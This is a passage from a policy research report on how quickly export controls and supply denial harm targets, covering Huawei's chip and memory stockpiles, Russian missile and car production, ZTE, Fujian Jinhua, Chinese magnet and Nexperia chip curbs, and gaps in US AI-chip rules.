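| 2024 | 507,000 | Estimated shipments of all models (The Decoder) |
| 2025 | 400,000 | Reported target for the 910B and 910C (Blablová and Rahman) |
| 2025 | 805,000 | Projected shipments of all models (The Decoder) |
| 2026 | 600,000 | Reported target for the 910C alone (Particle.news) |

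These figures are a poor guide to what SMIC can do, because Huawei also had a large stock of processor dies (the bare chips inside the package) made by TSMC. SemiAnalysis estimates that Huawei acquired more than 2.9 million of them despite the controls. SemiAnalysis's totals for 2024 and 2025 come to about 1.3 million Ascends, with one or two dies each, so the stockpile was large enough for all of them, though SMIC was also making Ascend dies by then. In September 2025, SemiAnalysis expected the TSMC dies to run out within nine months.

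By that time, high-bandwidth memory (HBM) had replaced SMIC as Huawei's main bottleneck, according to SemiAnalysis's *Huawei Ascend Production Ramp* (Patel, Kourabi and colleagues, 2025). An AI chip needs HBM, stacks of memory chips that sit beside the processor, to supply data fast enough to keep the processor busy. Chinese companies had stockpiled about 11.4 million stacks from Samsung, according to Design & Reuse's *China's AI Chip Ambitions Limited by HBM Memory Supply, Notes Report*.

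That stockpile would last about 21 months at a production rate of 805,000 chips a year. A 910C has 128 gigabytes of memory, or eight stacks of 16 gigabytes, so the stockpile would be enough for about 1.4 million chips. Counting from the December 2024 controls, it would run out around September 2026. It would run out sooner if other Chinese chipmakers used some of it, and later if Huawei made more of the 910B, which needs half as much memory. So the lag for HBM may be a little under two years, most of it due to the stockpile.

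Chinese HBM could make up for some of the loss. The memory maker CXMT has lacked the equipment to turn ordinary memory into HBM, but Wccftech reports that SemiAnalysis thought China could make HBM3E, a fairly recent type, by 2026. Huawei promised its own HBM for a chip due in early 2026, according to Tom's Hardware's *Huawei reveals long-range Ascend chip roadmap*. Epoch AI still calls HBM the key bottleneck and does not expect Chinese production to grow fast enough for Huawei to catch up with Nvidia by 2030. It estimates that Huawei produces less than 4% as much computing power a year as Nvidia.

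This is consistent with Liang and Li's emphasis on SMIC's capacity, because they were writing about 15 chipmakers. Huawei is one of SMIC's most important customers and could also use dies from TSMC. A smaller company without either advantage could easily run short of processors first.

### Does the damage shrink with time?

Critics say the controls have pushed China to replace foreign technology sooner, so any damage will fade. An opinion article in Tech Policy Press argues that the controls helped convince Chinese officials and companies that self-sufficiency had become necessary. *SMIC’s Q3 net profit more than doubles as domestic chip substitution accelerates* (Ma, 2026), published by the state-run Global Times, cites industry observers who call the switch to domestic chips irreversible.

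Chinese toolmakers have gained customers at home. Fuller reports that their share of Chinese chip factories' purchases of deposition machines, which lay thin films on a wafer, rose from 8.5% in 2020 to 25% in the first ten months of 2022. Most of these gains were in older processes, and Chinese companies had no commercial presence in lithography in late 2023.

CSIS argues that China's drive for self-sufficiency predates the controls. The Chinese government's 2015 roadmap already called for domestic EUV machines by 2030. According to CSIS's *China's Localization Drive in Semiconductors Gains Impetus from Allied Chip Export Controls*, public funding for the drive has reached an estimated $150 billion. Chinese toolmakers' research spending grew very fast before and after the controls, though somewhat more slowly after 2021. China also came to dominate the production of solar-cell equipment,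 on which the United States had placed no controls.

CSIS accepts that the controls made Chinese companies more determined. In 2019, before any significant US controls applied to YMTC, the company and its suppliers reportedly already had more than 800 people working full time to remove American technology. But determination isn't enough to build chipmaking equipment, and the later controls also cut Chinese toolmakers off from American parts and expertise. In 2023 those toolmakers still supplied only 10 to 15% of the equipment that chipmakers in China bought.

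In September 2026, TechRadar's *US export controls actually helped China iron out tech supply chain 'chokepoints'* made the critics' case using a count of stock market listings. The count, which TechRadar took from the South China Morning Post and attributed to "new Morgan Stanley data", covers 229 companies that went public on Shanghai's Star Market between 2022 and 2026. About one in five of the companies that listed in 2026 worked on technologies for which China depends on other countries, compared with fewer than one in ten in 2022.

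That is evidence of where Chinese investment is going, but it doesn't show that any of these companies has made a good substitute for a foreign product, or that they went public because of the controls. Companies often list years after they start, so some of those listing in 2026 probably existed before the October 2022 controls.

China makes more and better chips than it did in 2020, as the critics say, but it has fallen further behind the leaders. Epoch AI expects Nvidia's best chip to outperform Huawei's by about 17.5 times on paper within a year. The gap matters less for a single prohibited training run, because a country years behind Nvidia could still make enough chips for one.

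## When did the controls of 2022 affect Russian weapons production?

Russia lost far more suppliers at once than Huawei and SMIC did, since the United States tightened its controls on those two companies over several years. After Russia invaded Ukraine on February 24, 2022, a coalition led by the United States, the European Union, Britain and Japan restricted sales of the foreign parts on which Russian weapons depend. Taiwan and South Korea, two of the largest chip producers, joined. Russia's imports of those parts fell by about half within weeks, but by the end of the year they were above their 2021 average. Its factories went on to make several times as many missiles as before the war. The controls did damage slowly, mostly through higher prices, poorer parts and late deliveries.

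### Imports before and after the invasion

For *Strengthening Sanctions to Stop Western Technology from Helping Russia's Military Industrial Complex* (2023), Bilousova, Gribanovskiy and colleagues examined 58 pieces of Russian military equipment recovered in Ukraine and traced the 1,057 foreign components they found inside to 155 manufacturers. They then listed the kinds of goods these companies sold to Russia, removed the purely civilian ones, and used shipment records to add up all Russian imports of the rest. They used data from the KSE Institute, a research center at the Kyiv School of Economics.

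The table's figures for March to September 2022 are approximate because they are calculated from the percentages and annual total that Bilousova and colleagues give.

| Period | Imports per month |
|---|---|
| January–September 2021 | $2.2 billion |
| October 2021 | $3.2 billion |
| November 2021 | $3.5 billion |
| December 2021 | $4.5 billion |
| January–February 2022 | $2.9 billion |
| March–June 2022 | about $1.5 billion |
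| July–September 2022 | about $1.9 billion |
| October–December 2022 | $2.8 billion |

The surge in late 2021 was probably stockpiling, although some of it may have been a recovery from the pandemic. Purchases of the most sensitive chips rose even more steeply. Russia usually bought about $20 million worth a month from the Netherlands, then its main supplier, but bought $63 million in December 2021.

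The surge was worth more than the whole shortfall that followed. Russia spent about $4.6 billion more from October to December 2021 than it would have at the earlier rate, and about $3.7 billion less from March to September 2022. The comparison is crude, because Russia needed more parts once it was at war, and extra stock of one part can't make up for a shortage of another.

Russia's chip imports recovered fastest. They fell 48% in March and April 2022, returned to their previous level by May, and were more than double their 2021 average in the last quarter of 2022.

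Later figures look much worse for Russia, but they are incomplete. Risinger, Talalaievskyi and Hilgenstock (2026), in *Russian CHP Imports Tracker*, also from the KSE Institute, found that imports of the 50 types of goods most critical to the war had fallen by more than half for an extended period. Russia had stopped publishing detailed trade data, and unofficial copies of its customs records became incomplete after 2023, so Risinger and colleagues relied on what other countries reported selling to Russia. Those countries have reasons to hide these sales, and the KSE team acknowledges that its method undercounts them.

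The two results may also differ because the later one covers a much narrower group of goods. In a Bank of Finland study, *Latest developments in Russian imports of sanctioned technology products*, Simola (2023) found that imports of most sanctioned technology products fell considerably between the first half of 2021 and the first half of 2023, while some rose substantially. Russia could probably buy as much as before overall but still not get every sensitive part it wanted.

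### New suppliers, higher prices

Huawei needed processors that only one or two factories in the world could make, but most Russian weapons use much more ordinary chips that are sold in many countries. Feldstein and Brauer (2024), in *Why Russia Has Been So Resilient to Western Export Controls*, note that chips from household appliances are often good enough for a cruise missile or a tank. These chips tolerate less heat than military versions, so Russian manufacturers add heat sinks and insulation.

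Russia depends on foreign factories even for fairly old chip designs. Its own chip factories work at 65 nanometers, about fifteen years behind American ones. Russian companies that design more modern processors therefore need foreign manufacturers, and the leading contract manufacturers are in Taiwan and South Korea, which are both in the coalition. For processors and several other kinds of chip, Russia turned mainly to Hong Kong. In *Russian CHP Imports Tracker*, the second edition of the KSE study, Risinger and Hilgenstock (2026) suspect that most of the chips arriving from there are still products of coalition companies.

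China did not impose controls, but its sales to Russia also fell at first, probably because many of the goods made or sold there belonged to Western companies. China then became by far the largest supplier, as its share of Russia's imports of the 50 critical types rose from 25–30% before the war to 75–85%. In the last quarter of 2022, Chinese intermediaries handled more than three-quarters of Russia's purchases from the 155 manufacturers, up from 22% in 2021.

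Trade through Russia's neighbors was often small, though it drew a lot of attention. According to RUSI's *The Impact of Sanctions and Alliances on Russian Military Capabilities*, Kazakhstan's monthly exports of one class of microelectronics to Russia rose more than sixfold, but only to about $1.4 million. Russia was importing about $200 million worth of semiconductors a month in 2022.

The new suppliers charged more. Risinger and Hilgenstock estimate that by 2025 Russia paid about four times what China's other customers paid for critical goods, a premium of about 300%. But across all suppliers, they estimate that Russia paid less than 50% above world prices for most of the war. In the two most valuable categories, suppliers other than China charged Russia little or nothing extra. The estimates depend heavily on how analysts treat extreme values and combine prices of very different goods.

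The Bank of Finland found a smaller increase by comparing prices over time. It estimated that Chinese prices for sanctioned goods sold to Russia rose 87% between 2021 and 2024, according to Fortune (2025). The value of Chinese ball bearings sold to Russia rose 76%, while the quantity fell 13%, so each bearing cost about twice as much. In Turkey, prices of sanctioned goods rose 25–55% relative to other exports to Russia, according to Ukrinform's *China raises prices on military-related exports to Russia due to sanctions*. CEPII (2025), a French economics institute, estimated that prices of Russian imports in general rose 12%.

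The most useful figure for weapons comes from internal documents in which Russia's defense ministry attributed a 30% rise in the price of microelectronic components to sanctions. Watling and Somerville (2024) saw the documents and call the increase "not trivial" but manageable in *A Methodology for Degrading the Arms of the Russian Federation*, a study for the London defense institute RUSI.

Because prices rose, imports recovered less in 2022 than their dollar value implies. In the last quarter, that value was 9% above the 2021 average. If Russia paid 30% more for everything, it received about 16% fewer goods than the 2021 average.

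### The priority list and the threat to banks

At first, customs officers in the coalition often couldn't tell whether a shipment was restricted, because each country had its own list of controlled goods and the lists didn't match the codes that customs officers use. In 2023 the United States, the EU, Britain and Japan began to agree on a shared list of high-priority items. The list now has 50 types of goods, which the KSE Institute tracks, sorted into six tiers by importance. When the governments began this work, at least ten months after the invasion, Russian imports had already recovered.

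Any quick effect of the list is hard to find. Imports of some critical components fell 14% in the first quarter of 2023, but Bilousova and colleagues could not tell whether Russia was having more trouble buying them or was hiding its purchases better. In mid-2024, Watling and Somerville judged that enough components had reached the Russian arms industry throughout the war.

On December 22, 2023, President Biden signed an order that allowed the Treasury to sanction foreign banks handling payments for Russia's military industry. The order could put pressure on traders in third countries who don't care about American export controls, because their banks probably need access to dollars.

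India shows how long that threat could take to work. In 2023 it sold Russia between $1 million and $10 million a month of goods in one tier, which includes electronic components, navigation equipment and cameras. After the order, the trade grew, reaching $69 million in June 2024. In July, Deputy Treasury Secretary Wally Adeyemo reportedly sent the Indian Banks' Association a warning letter. Sales rose to $137 million in August, then fell to $7 million in September.

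The trade collapsed within about two months of the letter, but almost nine months after the order. Risinger and colleagues attribute the collapse mainly to the American threat, and to a lesser extent to efforts by Russia and India to balance their trade. They report similar warnings and changes in behavior in Central Asia.

The threat had a less clear effect on China, Russia's main supplier. China's premium did not rise immediately after the order, and China still provides most of Russia's critical goods.

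### Why Russia did not run out of missiles

The shortage of early 2022 stopped at least one weapons plant. Uralvagonzavod, Russia's only tank producer, halted work in March 2022, mainly because it lacked bearings. It later resumed and ran around the clock, though it mostly repaired and modernized old tanks. Turkey became Russia's largest supplier of bearings in 2022.

Many people expected missile production to suffer too. At the end of 2022, Ukraine's military intelligence chief, Kyrylo Budanov, claimed that Russia had almost run out of Iskander ballistic missiles, according to the Kyiv Independent. Some analysts had estimated that Russia could make only about three Kh-101 cruise missiles a month, but FDD's Long War Journal (2022) challenged that figure using serial numbers from wreckage. In April 2023, the Foreign Policy Research Institute's *Russia's Military Industry Forecast 2023-2025*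 (2023) said the embargo made further development of the Russian arms industry doubtful.

Russia's stockpile of finished missiles was low, with about 50 Iskander-M missiles left at the start of 2023, according to a Ukrainian intelligence estimate. But a stockpile shrinks whenever an army fires missiles faster than its factories make them, even if production is rising. Russia filled part of the gap with Iranian attack drones, starting in August 2022, and by firing air-defense missiles at ground targets, although they are very inaccurate in that role.

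The table combines production estimates with orders, which are not the same as deliveries. Watling and Somerville took most of the early figures from Russian documents. Some later figures come from procurement documents described in Militarnyi's *From Kalibr to Kinzhal* and Missile Matters' *How Many Ballistic Missiles Is Russia Producing?*. Others come from Ukrainian intelligence, as reported in Romanenko (2026), *Russia can launch up to 100 ballistic missiles against Ukraine per month*, and the Kyiv Independent's *Ukraine's military intelligence reveals Russian missile production figures 'exceeding monthly targets'*.

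| Year | Kh-101 cruise missiles | Iskander-M ballistic missiles |
|---|---|---|
| 2021 | 56 made | about 6 a month |
| 2023 | 420 made | over 18 a month by early 2024 |
| 2024 | 525 ordered | 598 ordered |
| 2025 | 700 ordered | 643 ordered |
| 2026 | 87 made in July | up to 700 planned |

For 2022, Bilousova and colleagues give only the year's total, which was 512 missiles across the main types, or about 43 a month. By June 2025, Ukrainian intelligence put output at up to 195 a month, though the two counts may not include exactly the same types.

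Ukrainian estimates of Russia's missile supply may be too low or too high. *Another massive Russian air attack on Kyiv. Day 1217 of the war* (Wilk and Żochowski, 2025) argues that in late 2022 and early 2023 the Ukrainian government stressed that Russia was running out of missiles because it wanted to reassure its own people. Later it had reason to stress how many missiles Russia was making, because it wanted more air-defense missiles from the West.

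Russia also probably made fewer Iskander-Ms than it ordered. Missile Matters estimates that Russia fired no more than 200 to 250 in 2024 and 350 to 400 in 2025, and wreckage from earlier in the war showed that it tended to use missiles soon after making them. But 200 a year would still be almost three times the prewar rate, so the evidence for an increase doesn't depend on the highest figures.

### How far the stockpile of parts could stretch

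In late 2022, Conflict Armament Research, which examines weapons recovered from war zones, studied the remains of two Kh-101 missiles. Russia had built both within about two months of using them, well after the controls began. But a factory can put old parts in a new missile, so these dates don't support the conclusion of Bilousova and colleagues that the components were not from old stocks. In Russian weapons generally, most components that investigators could date were made between 2014 and 2021, according to Conflict Armament Research's *Dating newly produced Russian missiles used in Kyiv attacks*.

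Russian arms makers reportedly kept enough parts for about three years of production under long-term contracts. How long that stock protected them depends on the production rate it was meant for. The factory making Kh-101 missiles produced 56 in 2021 but had a target of 350. Three years of parts at the actual rate would have been enough for 168 missiles, less than five months of production in 2023. At the target rate, the stock would have been enough for 1,050 missiles and would have lasted until about the end of 2024 if the factory met its orders.

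Production was even higher in 2026. The stockpile may have kept the factory running through the worst months of 2022, but the later growth required new imports or substitutes.

### Court cases and poorer parts

Lawsuits between Russian companies are some of the most concrete evidence of damage. The Insider, an investigative news outlet, examined rulings involving nine defense contractors, and Euromaidan Press' *Sanctions hit harder than bombs* summarizes the findings. One contractor rejected Chinese programmable chips because they did not work with the defense ministry's software. Another refused a batch of microchips covered in scratches, which suggested that someone had removed them from old equipment for resale.

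Other cases involved whole systems. A plant failed to deliver the sonar for two new warships because it could not get foreign components. The Russian parts it tried instead also contained foreign chips. A drone project stalled over electrical connectors, and a space company lost its supply of Swiss frequency generators after the Swiss authorities intervened. Suppliers also told the courts that banks in Turkey and Kyrgyzstan had closed accounts needed for imports.

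These lawsuits show that particular projects stalled for lack of foreign parts. Euromaidan Press presents them as proof of systemic failure, but they can't show what share of deliveries failed, because companies sue over the contracts that go wrong.

Russia has also turned to substitute parts for weapons that it still produces in large numbers. Refurbished tanks that once had French thermal sights now have Chinese or Belarusian ones, which Watling and Somerville consider less capable but adequate. In 2025 Ukrainian authorities reported finding more Russian and Belarusian electronics in missile wreckage. These were worse than Western equivalents, but the missiles still worked.

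Russia may have achieved some of the growth in missile output by accepting lower quality. Vadym Skibitskyi, deputy head of Ukraine's military intelligence, said in August 2026 that Russian plants were making more ballistic missiles partly because they had simplified their technical checks. Russia had also stopped making the Kinzhal, an air-launched ballistic missile, in April, which freed rocket fuel for other types. Skibitskyi also attributed that decision to the Kinzhal's poor accuracy, so the lack of one input does not fully explain it.

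In *The Russian arms industry and sanctions*, Facon (2026), a specialist on the Russian military at a French research institute, considers slow degradation more likely than collapse. Supply has become less reliable, counterfeit parts are common, and disruptions make it harder to plan production. Shortages of specific components have caused visible problems in aircraft, space equipment, precision targeting instruments and shipbuilding. Facon adds that Russian arms makers are used to working below the highest technical standards. Some components in their weapons use 25-year-old designs and are plentiful on the secondhand market, which controls hardly reach.

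### Controls and war spending

Watling and Somerville conclude from the growth in missile production that the controls "entirely failed to slow production". Rising output alone doesn't prove this, because Russia was also spending far more on weapons. Chatham House reported that defense spending would exceed 6% of GDP in 2024, and that about a third of the state budget would go to the war and the arms industry. Arms factories added shifts and hired thousands of workers from other industries, offering up to double the national median wage.

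Russia could also draw on what it had inherited from the Soviet Union. In October 2023 the government let arms companies use reserve production capacity that it had required them to maintain in case of war. Russia was expected to produce roughly 1,500 tanks in 2024, but about 85% of them were old ones taken from storage, so the total is weak evidence of whether Russia could build new tanks without foreign parts. Annual production of the main caliber of artillery shell quadrupled between early 2022 and early 2023, but this is also weak evidence of whether Russia could do without foreign parts, because shells depend mostly on explosives and metal.

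The Kh-101 is a better test, because it relies heavily on Western electronics and its production targets are known. In 2021, before the new controls, the factory made only 16% of its target. In 2022 the ministry raised the target to 460 a year, and in 2023 the factory made 420, or 91% of it. If Russia would have just met that target with free access to parts, the controls reduced production by at most 40 missiles in 2023. The ministry may have set the target lower because of the controls, in which case the reduction was larger. Still, money and extra shifts raised production by more than the controls reduced it.

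Militarnyi's *Russia Increases Kh-101 Missile Production Despite Component Shortages* reported that the factory was making about 50 missiles a month, but was working around the clock and was short of key components.

In *Military-Industrial Complex and Sanctions Impact*, Hawn argues that total output is the wrong measure. Russia makes more weapons but has lost much of its ability to produce modern ones in quantity, and Hawn says sanctions directly caused the shift to simple munitions and refurbished equipment. But an army fighting a war of attrition would want more shells and cheap drones even without sanctions, so only part of the shift can be due to the controls.

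Arms exports are similarly weak evidence of the controls' effect. They fell 92% between 2021 and 2024, according to Hawn, but Russia also needed the weapons for itself. Its share of the world arms market had already dropped from 22% in 2013–17 to 16% in 2018–22, a period mostly before the new controls.

The five dates used for Huawei therefore give no single lag for Russia. The supply of parts fell within weeks, and tank production stopped briefly in the first month or so. The controls may have kept missile production lower than it would otherwise have been, but nobody has shown when that began or by how much. Their effect may become easier to measure if war spending stops pushing production up. By early 2025 the stores of Soviet equipment were running low, and Facon cites signs that growth in military industry was slowing late that year. Missile production had not slowed by July 2026, when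 the Kh-101 factory made 87 missiles against a monthly target of 72.

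## When has denial done damage within weeks?

Russia's missile output grew after the invasion of Ukraine, but its car plants nearly stopped within three months. The table compares the car plants with four other cases in which the damage came about as fast. In the last two, China cut off the supplies.

| Target | Denial began | First damage | How it ended |
|---|---|---|---|
| ZTE, a Chinese telecom company | April 15, 2018 | Main operations had stopped by May 9 | The US lifted its ban on July 13 |
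| Fujian Jinhua, a Chinese chipmaker | October 30, 2018 | Expansion stopped within days | Jinhua gave up making memory chips |
| Russian car plants | After February 24, 2022 | Lada assembly stopped on March 5 | Output partly recovered with Chinese parts |
| Foreign carmakers needing Chinese magnets | April 2025 | Ford closed a plant for a week in May | China issued export licenses |
| Carmakers needing Nexperia's chips | September or October 2025 | Honda cut output on October 27 | The dispute began to ease |

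### ZTE

ZTE was China's second-largest maker of telecom equipment, after Huawei. In 2017 it admitted to 380 violations of US export rules, and the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) agreed to suspend a ban on sales to the company as part of a settlement. In March 2018 ZTE admitted that it had lied about disciplining 39 employees involved in the violations. BIS activated the ban on April 15, according to its *Order Terminating Denial Order Issued on April 15, 2018* (2018).

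That was a Sunday, and American suppliers had no warning or grace period, according to *ZTE Trade Controls Denial Order* (2018), a briefing by the law firm Orrick. The order also barred anyone from using American parts to service equipment ZTE already owned, according to Covington (2018), another law firm.

On May 9, 24 days later, ZTE told investors that its "major operating activities" had ceased (Meyer, 2018, *One of the World's Biggest Phone Firms Is Stopping Operations*). It had essentially run out of inventory, according to the Los Angeles Times (2018), and couldn't replace parts such as Qualcomm's processors and Lumentum's optical chips. ZTE stopped selling phones on its own website, and carriers including Australia's Telstra stopped offering its devices.

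ZTE's business appears to have stopped almost completely. ZTE's *Interim Report 2018* (2018) gives revenue of 39.4 billion yuan for the first half of the year, down 27% from a year earlier. The shortfall equals about 49 days of revenue at the 2017 rate, close to the 52 days between the stop on May 9 and the end of June.

ZTE might have avoided such a quick collapse by stockpiling more parts. It had been under a suspended ban for a year, and BIS gave it notice and a chance to respond before activating the order, yet it had only about a month's stock of critical parts. Huawei was able to build a much larger stockpile because its main chip supplier kept delivering for 16 months after Huawei was listed.

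### Fujian Jinhua

Jinhua was a new company that planned to make DRAM, the working memory in phones and computers. By October 2018 it had a $6 billion plant and a pilot line producing 5,000 wafers a month, according to Bloomberg's *The Chipmaker Caught in U.S. Assault on China's Tech Ambitions* (2018). Its deadline for starting full production, at about 60,000 wafers a month, was only months away. Then the United States put it on the Entity List, effective October 30, and said it would presume that license applications should be denied. The U.S. Department of Commerce cited Jinhua's approaching expansion as a reason in its announcement, *Addition of Fujian Jinhua Integrated Circuit Company, Ltd to the Entity List* (2018).

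Engineers from Jinhua's equipment suppliers were working inside the factory at the time. Applied Materials' staff left on the day of the announcement, and KLA-Tencor and Lam Research recalled theirs too. ASML, although Dutch, pulled out within days and abandoned work on a second production line. On October 31 the Taiwanese chipmaker UMC suspended its work developing Jinhua's memory technology.

Silicon UK's *Chinese Chip Giant Fujian Jinhua To Cease DRAM Production After US Ban* reported that Jinhua's pilot line was due to stop by March 2019 because imported materials were running out. More than 200 of the roughly 300 engineers UMC had sent were back in Taiwan by then. So the lag was a few days for Jinhua's expansion and about four months for its existing production.

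The export ban may not have been the only cause. The Justice Department had also charged Jinhua and UMC with stealing trade secrets from the American memory maker Micron, which gave UMC another reason to leave. A US judge cleared Jinhua more than five years after the listing, according to the South China Morning Post's *Chinese chip maker cleared of spying charges*. By then the company had lost its chance to become an early Chinese leader in memory. CXMT, founded in the same year as Jinhua, launched its first major DRAM product in 2019 and now ranks fourth in the world by capacity, according to Xinhua's *IPO, innovation and industry* (2026). Jinhua might not have done as well, but CXMT's growth gives a rough idea of what it may have lost. However, Huawei engineers reportedly helped refit Jinhua's factory to make logic chips, according to Lu's *Blacklisted Chinese DRAM maker reportedly producing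 for Huawei*.

### Russian car plants

Russia built 108,000 cars in February 2022, 40,800 in March and 3,700 in May, according to The Moscow Times (2022). Its totals imply about 20,000 in April.

AvtoVAZ, which makes Ladas, stopped assembly on March 5, nine days after the invasion, and again from March 9 to 11. TASS's *Avtovaz resumes assembly of Lada Granta, Lada Niva cars* attributed the stoppages to an "ongoing crisis" in deliveries of electronic components. A worldwide chip shortage that predated the war may have left the company with unusually small stocks of these components. *Lada production halted due to lack of supplies* (Sergeev, 2022) reports that more than 20% of Lada parts came from abroad, mostly connectors and other electronics. AvtoVAZ could not sell cars without those parts, even if it had all the others.

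Much of the national decline in car production came from foreign companies' own decisions. Re: Russia, a research and analysis site, notes that foreign models assembled in Russia made up nearly two-thirds of prewar sales, and that all the plants making them stopped operating. BOFIT (2022), a Bank of Finland research institute, attributes the shortage of components partly to companies' decisions to leave. Demand was also collapsing, with new car sales down 84% in May, so nobody can say exactly how many cars went unbuilt because of missing parts. But weak demand doesn't explain AvtoVAZ's stoppages in March, which came too early and for too specific a reason.

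After a halt that began in late April, AvtoVAZ restarted production on June 8 with a simplified Lada Granta designed to avoid scarce imported parts, according to TASS's *Avtovaz resumes car production* (2022). The research firm Rhodium Group describes the Russian cars of this period as stripped-down and Soviet-style, without airbags or anti-lock brakes.

### Magnets and cheap chips in 2025

Cars contain many small magnets made from rare earths, a group of metals that come mostly from China. In April 2025 China began requiring export permits for several rare earths and magnets made from them. Applications sometimes ran to hundreds of pages, and China's magnet exports halved that month, according to Shepardson's *US Auto Plants Shut Down on Reduced China Rare-Earth Shipments*.

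Ford closed its Explorer plant in Chicago for a week in May. In mid-June its chief executive, Jim Farley, still described the supply as "hand-to-mouth" (Fortune, 2025). Suzuki stopped making most versions of its Swift in Japan from May 26 to June 6, and planned to restart partially on June 13 and fully after June 16, according to Autocar Professional. Both stoppages began less than two months after the controls.

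The Nexperia dispute involved a different cheap part, a simple chip that helps control power in cars. In September 2025 the Dutch government took control of Nexperia, a Dutch company with a Chinese owner, because it feared that technology would pass to the owner. China responded by banning exports of Nexperia's products from China, according to Reuters' *China Block on Nexperia Chip Shipments Hobble Global Carmakers*. Nexperia's Chinese plant had assembled about half of what the company sold.

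Honda began cutting output in the United States and Canada on October 27 and stopped its plant in Celaya, Mexico, a day later, according to Adnkronos' *Honda Halts Production at Mexico Plant amid Chip Shortage* (2025). The Mexican plant had built more than 190,000 vehicles the year before. Caixin Global (2025) reported that Honda also halved production in Ontario and planned to stop it completely on October 30, then resume at half capacity on November 6.

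On October 29, Nexperia told customers that it had stopped sending wafers to its Chinese plant. The company said the plant had refused to pay, according to Bloomberg Government's *Nexperia Says Payment Dispute Led to Supply Break With China* (2025). Even if China had lifted its export ban then, the plant would eventually have run out of wafers to turn into chips.

### What made the damage so fast?

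Small stocks are the most obvious explanation for the quick damage, and they fit every case except Jinhua, whose materials lasted about four months. Differences in stocks also help explain why companies in the same dispute suffered at different times. When Honda's Mexican plant stopped, Nissan still had enough Nexperia chips to last until the first week of November. Mercedes-Benz had enough for the short term, according to Transport Topics (2025).

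Phone and car factories also use up chips or magnets with every unit they make, so a small stock soon runs out. Jinhua instead depended on its suppliers' engineers to help run its machines and build its second line. SMIC bought equipment from some of the same companies, but it already had working factories when the United States listed it two years after Jinhua, and it kept producing.

None of the targets could find a good substitute in time. Jinhua could still get equipment from Naura, a Chinese toolmaker, but ASML's lithography machines were much harder to replace. AvtoVAZ was a partial exception, because about six weeks after the April halt it started building a car without many of the missing parts. A carmaker can do this if its buyers will accept fewer features, but a phone maker can't leave out the processor.

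American suppliers cut off ZTE and Jinhua immediately, but the magnet case shows that a partial cut can also do damage within weeks. If deliveries fell by half, a plant with three weeks' stock would run out in six weeks, which is roughly how long Ford and Suzuki lasted. Russia's case is harder to generalize from because foreign companies closed factories there that the rules would have let them keep open, and a government planning an embargo can't count on that.

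These five cases stand out because production stopped, so we can't use them to estimate how often such conditions stop production. Many carmakers bought Chinese magnets, and most of them didn't have to close a plant. In early June 2025, European suppliers were still warning of further effects as inventories ran down, according to Fortune (2025).

### How long did the damage last?

ZTE began to recover because the United States chose to lift its ban. Under a settlement on June 8, ZTE agreed to pay $1 billion and put another $400 million in escrow, and BIS lifted the ban on July 13, after 89 days. ZTE then had trouble persuading thousands of workers to return from distant provinces, and BloombergQuint's *Unshackled ZTE Needs Weeks to Get Business on Track, Sources Say* reported that it might not reach full capacity until August. In late August its chairman declared it "back on track", but Barrett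 (2018) argued in *Embattled ZTE Is Back on Track, But Its Core Problem Remains* that it was still just as vulnerable to another ban. BIS kept the power to impose a new ten-year ban if ZTE broke the terms of its probation.

China similarly eased the magnet shortage by giving temporary export licenses, some lasting six months, to suppliers of Ford, General Motors and Stellantis, according to Carscoops. The Nexperia dispute also showed signs of moving toward a resolution, the Macau Daily Times reported. The targets in these cases recovered when supplies resumed, before they had much time to find other sources, so these short stoppages are weak evidence about what a lasting embargo would do.

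The Russian case is more informative because most Western suppliers didn't come back. Chinese parts, especially complex ones such as automatic transmissions and electronics, allowed the auto industry to recover from its 2022 collapse, according to *Russia is grappling with an influx of Chinese-made cars* (2025), an analysis by OSW, a Warsaw research center. Russia made 5% more trucks in 2024 than in 2021. Car production recovered much less, reaching about 740,000 in 2024, compared with 1.4 million in 2021, according to S&P Global.

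By then, missing parts were no longer the only problem. Chinese brands' share of new car sales in Russia rose from 9% in 2021 to nearly 60% in 2024, and China exported most of those cars fully built. Production fell again in 2025, this time because of weak demand, according to *Russia automotive output slumps to levels of first months of Ukraine war* (Aris, 2025).

Production has since picked up. Russia's statistics agency counted 598,000 cars in the first nine months of 2026, according to the motoring magazine За рулем's *Выпуск легковых авто в России за девять месяцев вырос на 16%*. The industry ministry counted nearly 660,000, according to Xinhua's *Russia's passenger car production up 27 pct in first 9 months* (2026). Even at the ministry's rate, Russia would make about 880,000 cars in a full year, 37% fewer than in 2021.

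### Would an AI training run be as vulnerable?

A data center full of working AI chips lacks most of the weaknesses that let denial do damage so quickly in these cases. An owner who already has enough chips to finish the run has little need for a stock of spares or a substitute for Nvidia's next delivery. The run uses a great deal of electricity, but a ban on chip sales wouldn't cut that off. If the owner's staff can operate the data center, Nvidia can't stop the run by withdrawing its engineers.

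A violator whose data center is still under construction would be more like Jinhua. It might need deliveries and outside engineers before it could start the run, so a supplier that withdrew immediately could delay it. A violator that rents computing power abroad could also lose access quickly, because someone else owns the chips.

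## How much time goes into writing the rules and closing their gaps?

A government can cut off a company that rents AI chips abroad only if its rules cover rented chips. American rules did not cover them until November 2026, more than four years after the United States first restricted sales of its best AI chips to China.

BIS first restricted those sales in a letter to Nvidia in August 2022 and followed it with a general rule on October 7. The table shows four gaps in that rule and later ones. Each gap runs from the date of the rule that left it open to the date a later measure closing it took effect. The last column is rounded to the nearest half month.

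| What the rules missed | Gap opened | Gap closed | Months open |
|---|---|---|---|
| A800 and H800 chips | October 7, 2022 | October 23, 2023 | 12.5 |
| H20 chips | October 17, 2023 | April 9, 2025 | 18 |
| High-bandwidth memory (HBM) | October 7, 2022 | December 2, 2024 | 26 |
| Remote access | October 7, 2022 | November 19, 2026 | 49.5 |

### What the gaps let through

BIS scores chips by total processing performance, a chip's speed in trillions of operations per second multiplied by the number of bits in each number it works on. The 2022 rule restricted chips that scored at least 4,800 and could exchange data with other chips at 600 gigabytes per second or more. Nvidia's A100 met both tests. A month after the rule came out, Nvidia announced the A800, which had the same score but a slower connection, so it was legal to sell to China. The H800, a version of the H100 with a similarly slowed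 connection, followed in March 2023.

The Financial Times reported in August 2023 that Baidu, ByteDance, Tencent and Alibaba had ordered about 100,000 A800s for $1 billion, to be delivered that year. Those chips have about the same total TPP as 32,000 H100s. The four companies had also ordered $4 billion worth of Nvidia chips for delivery in 2024, though the next rule probably stopped some of those deliveries. Published counts of H800s are less complete. SemiAnalysis estimated in January 2025 that the Chinese developer DeepSeek alone had access to about 10,000.

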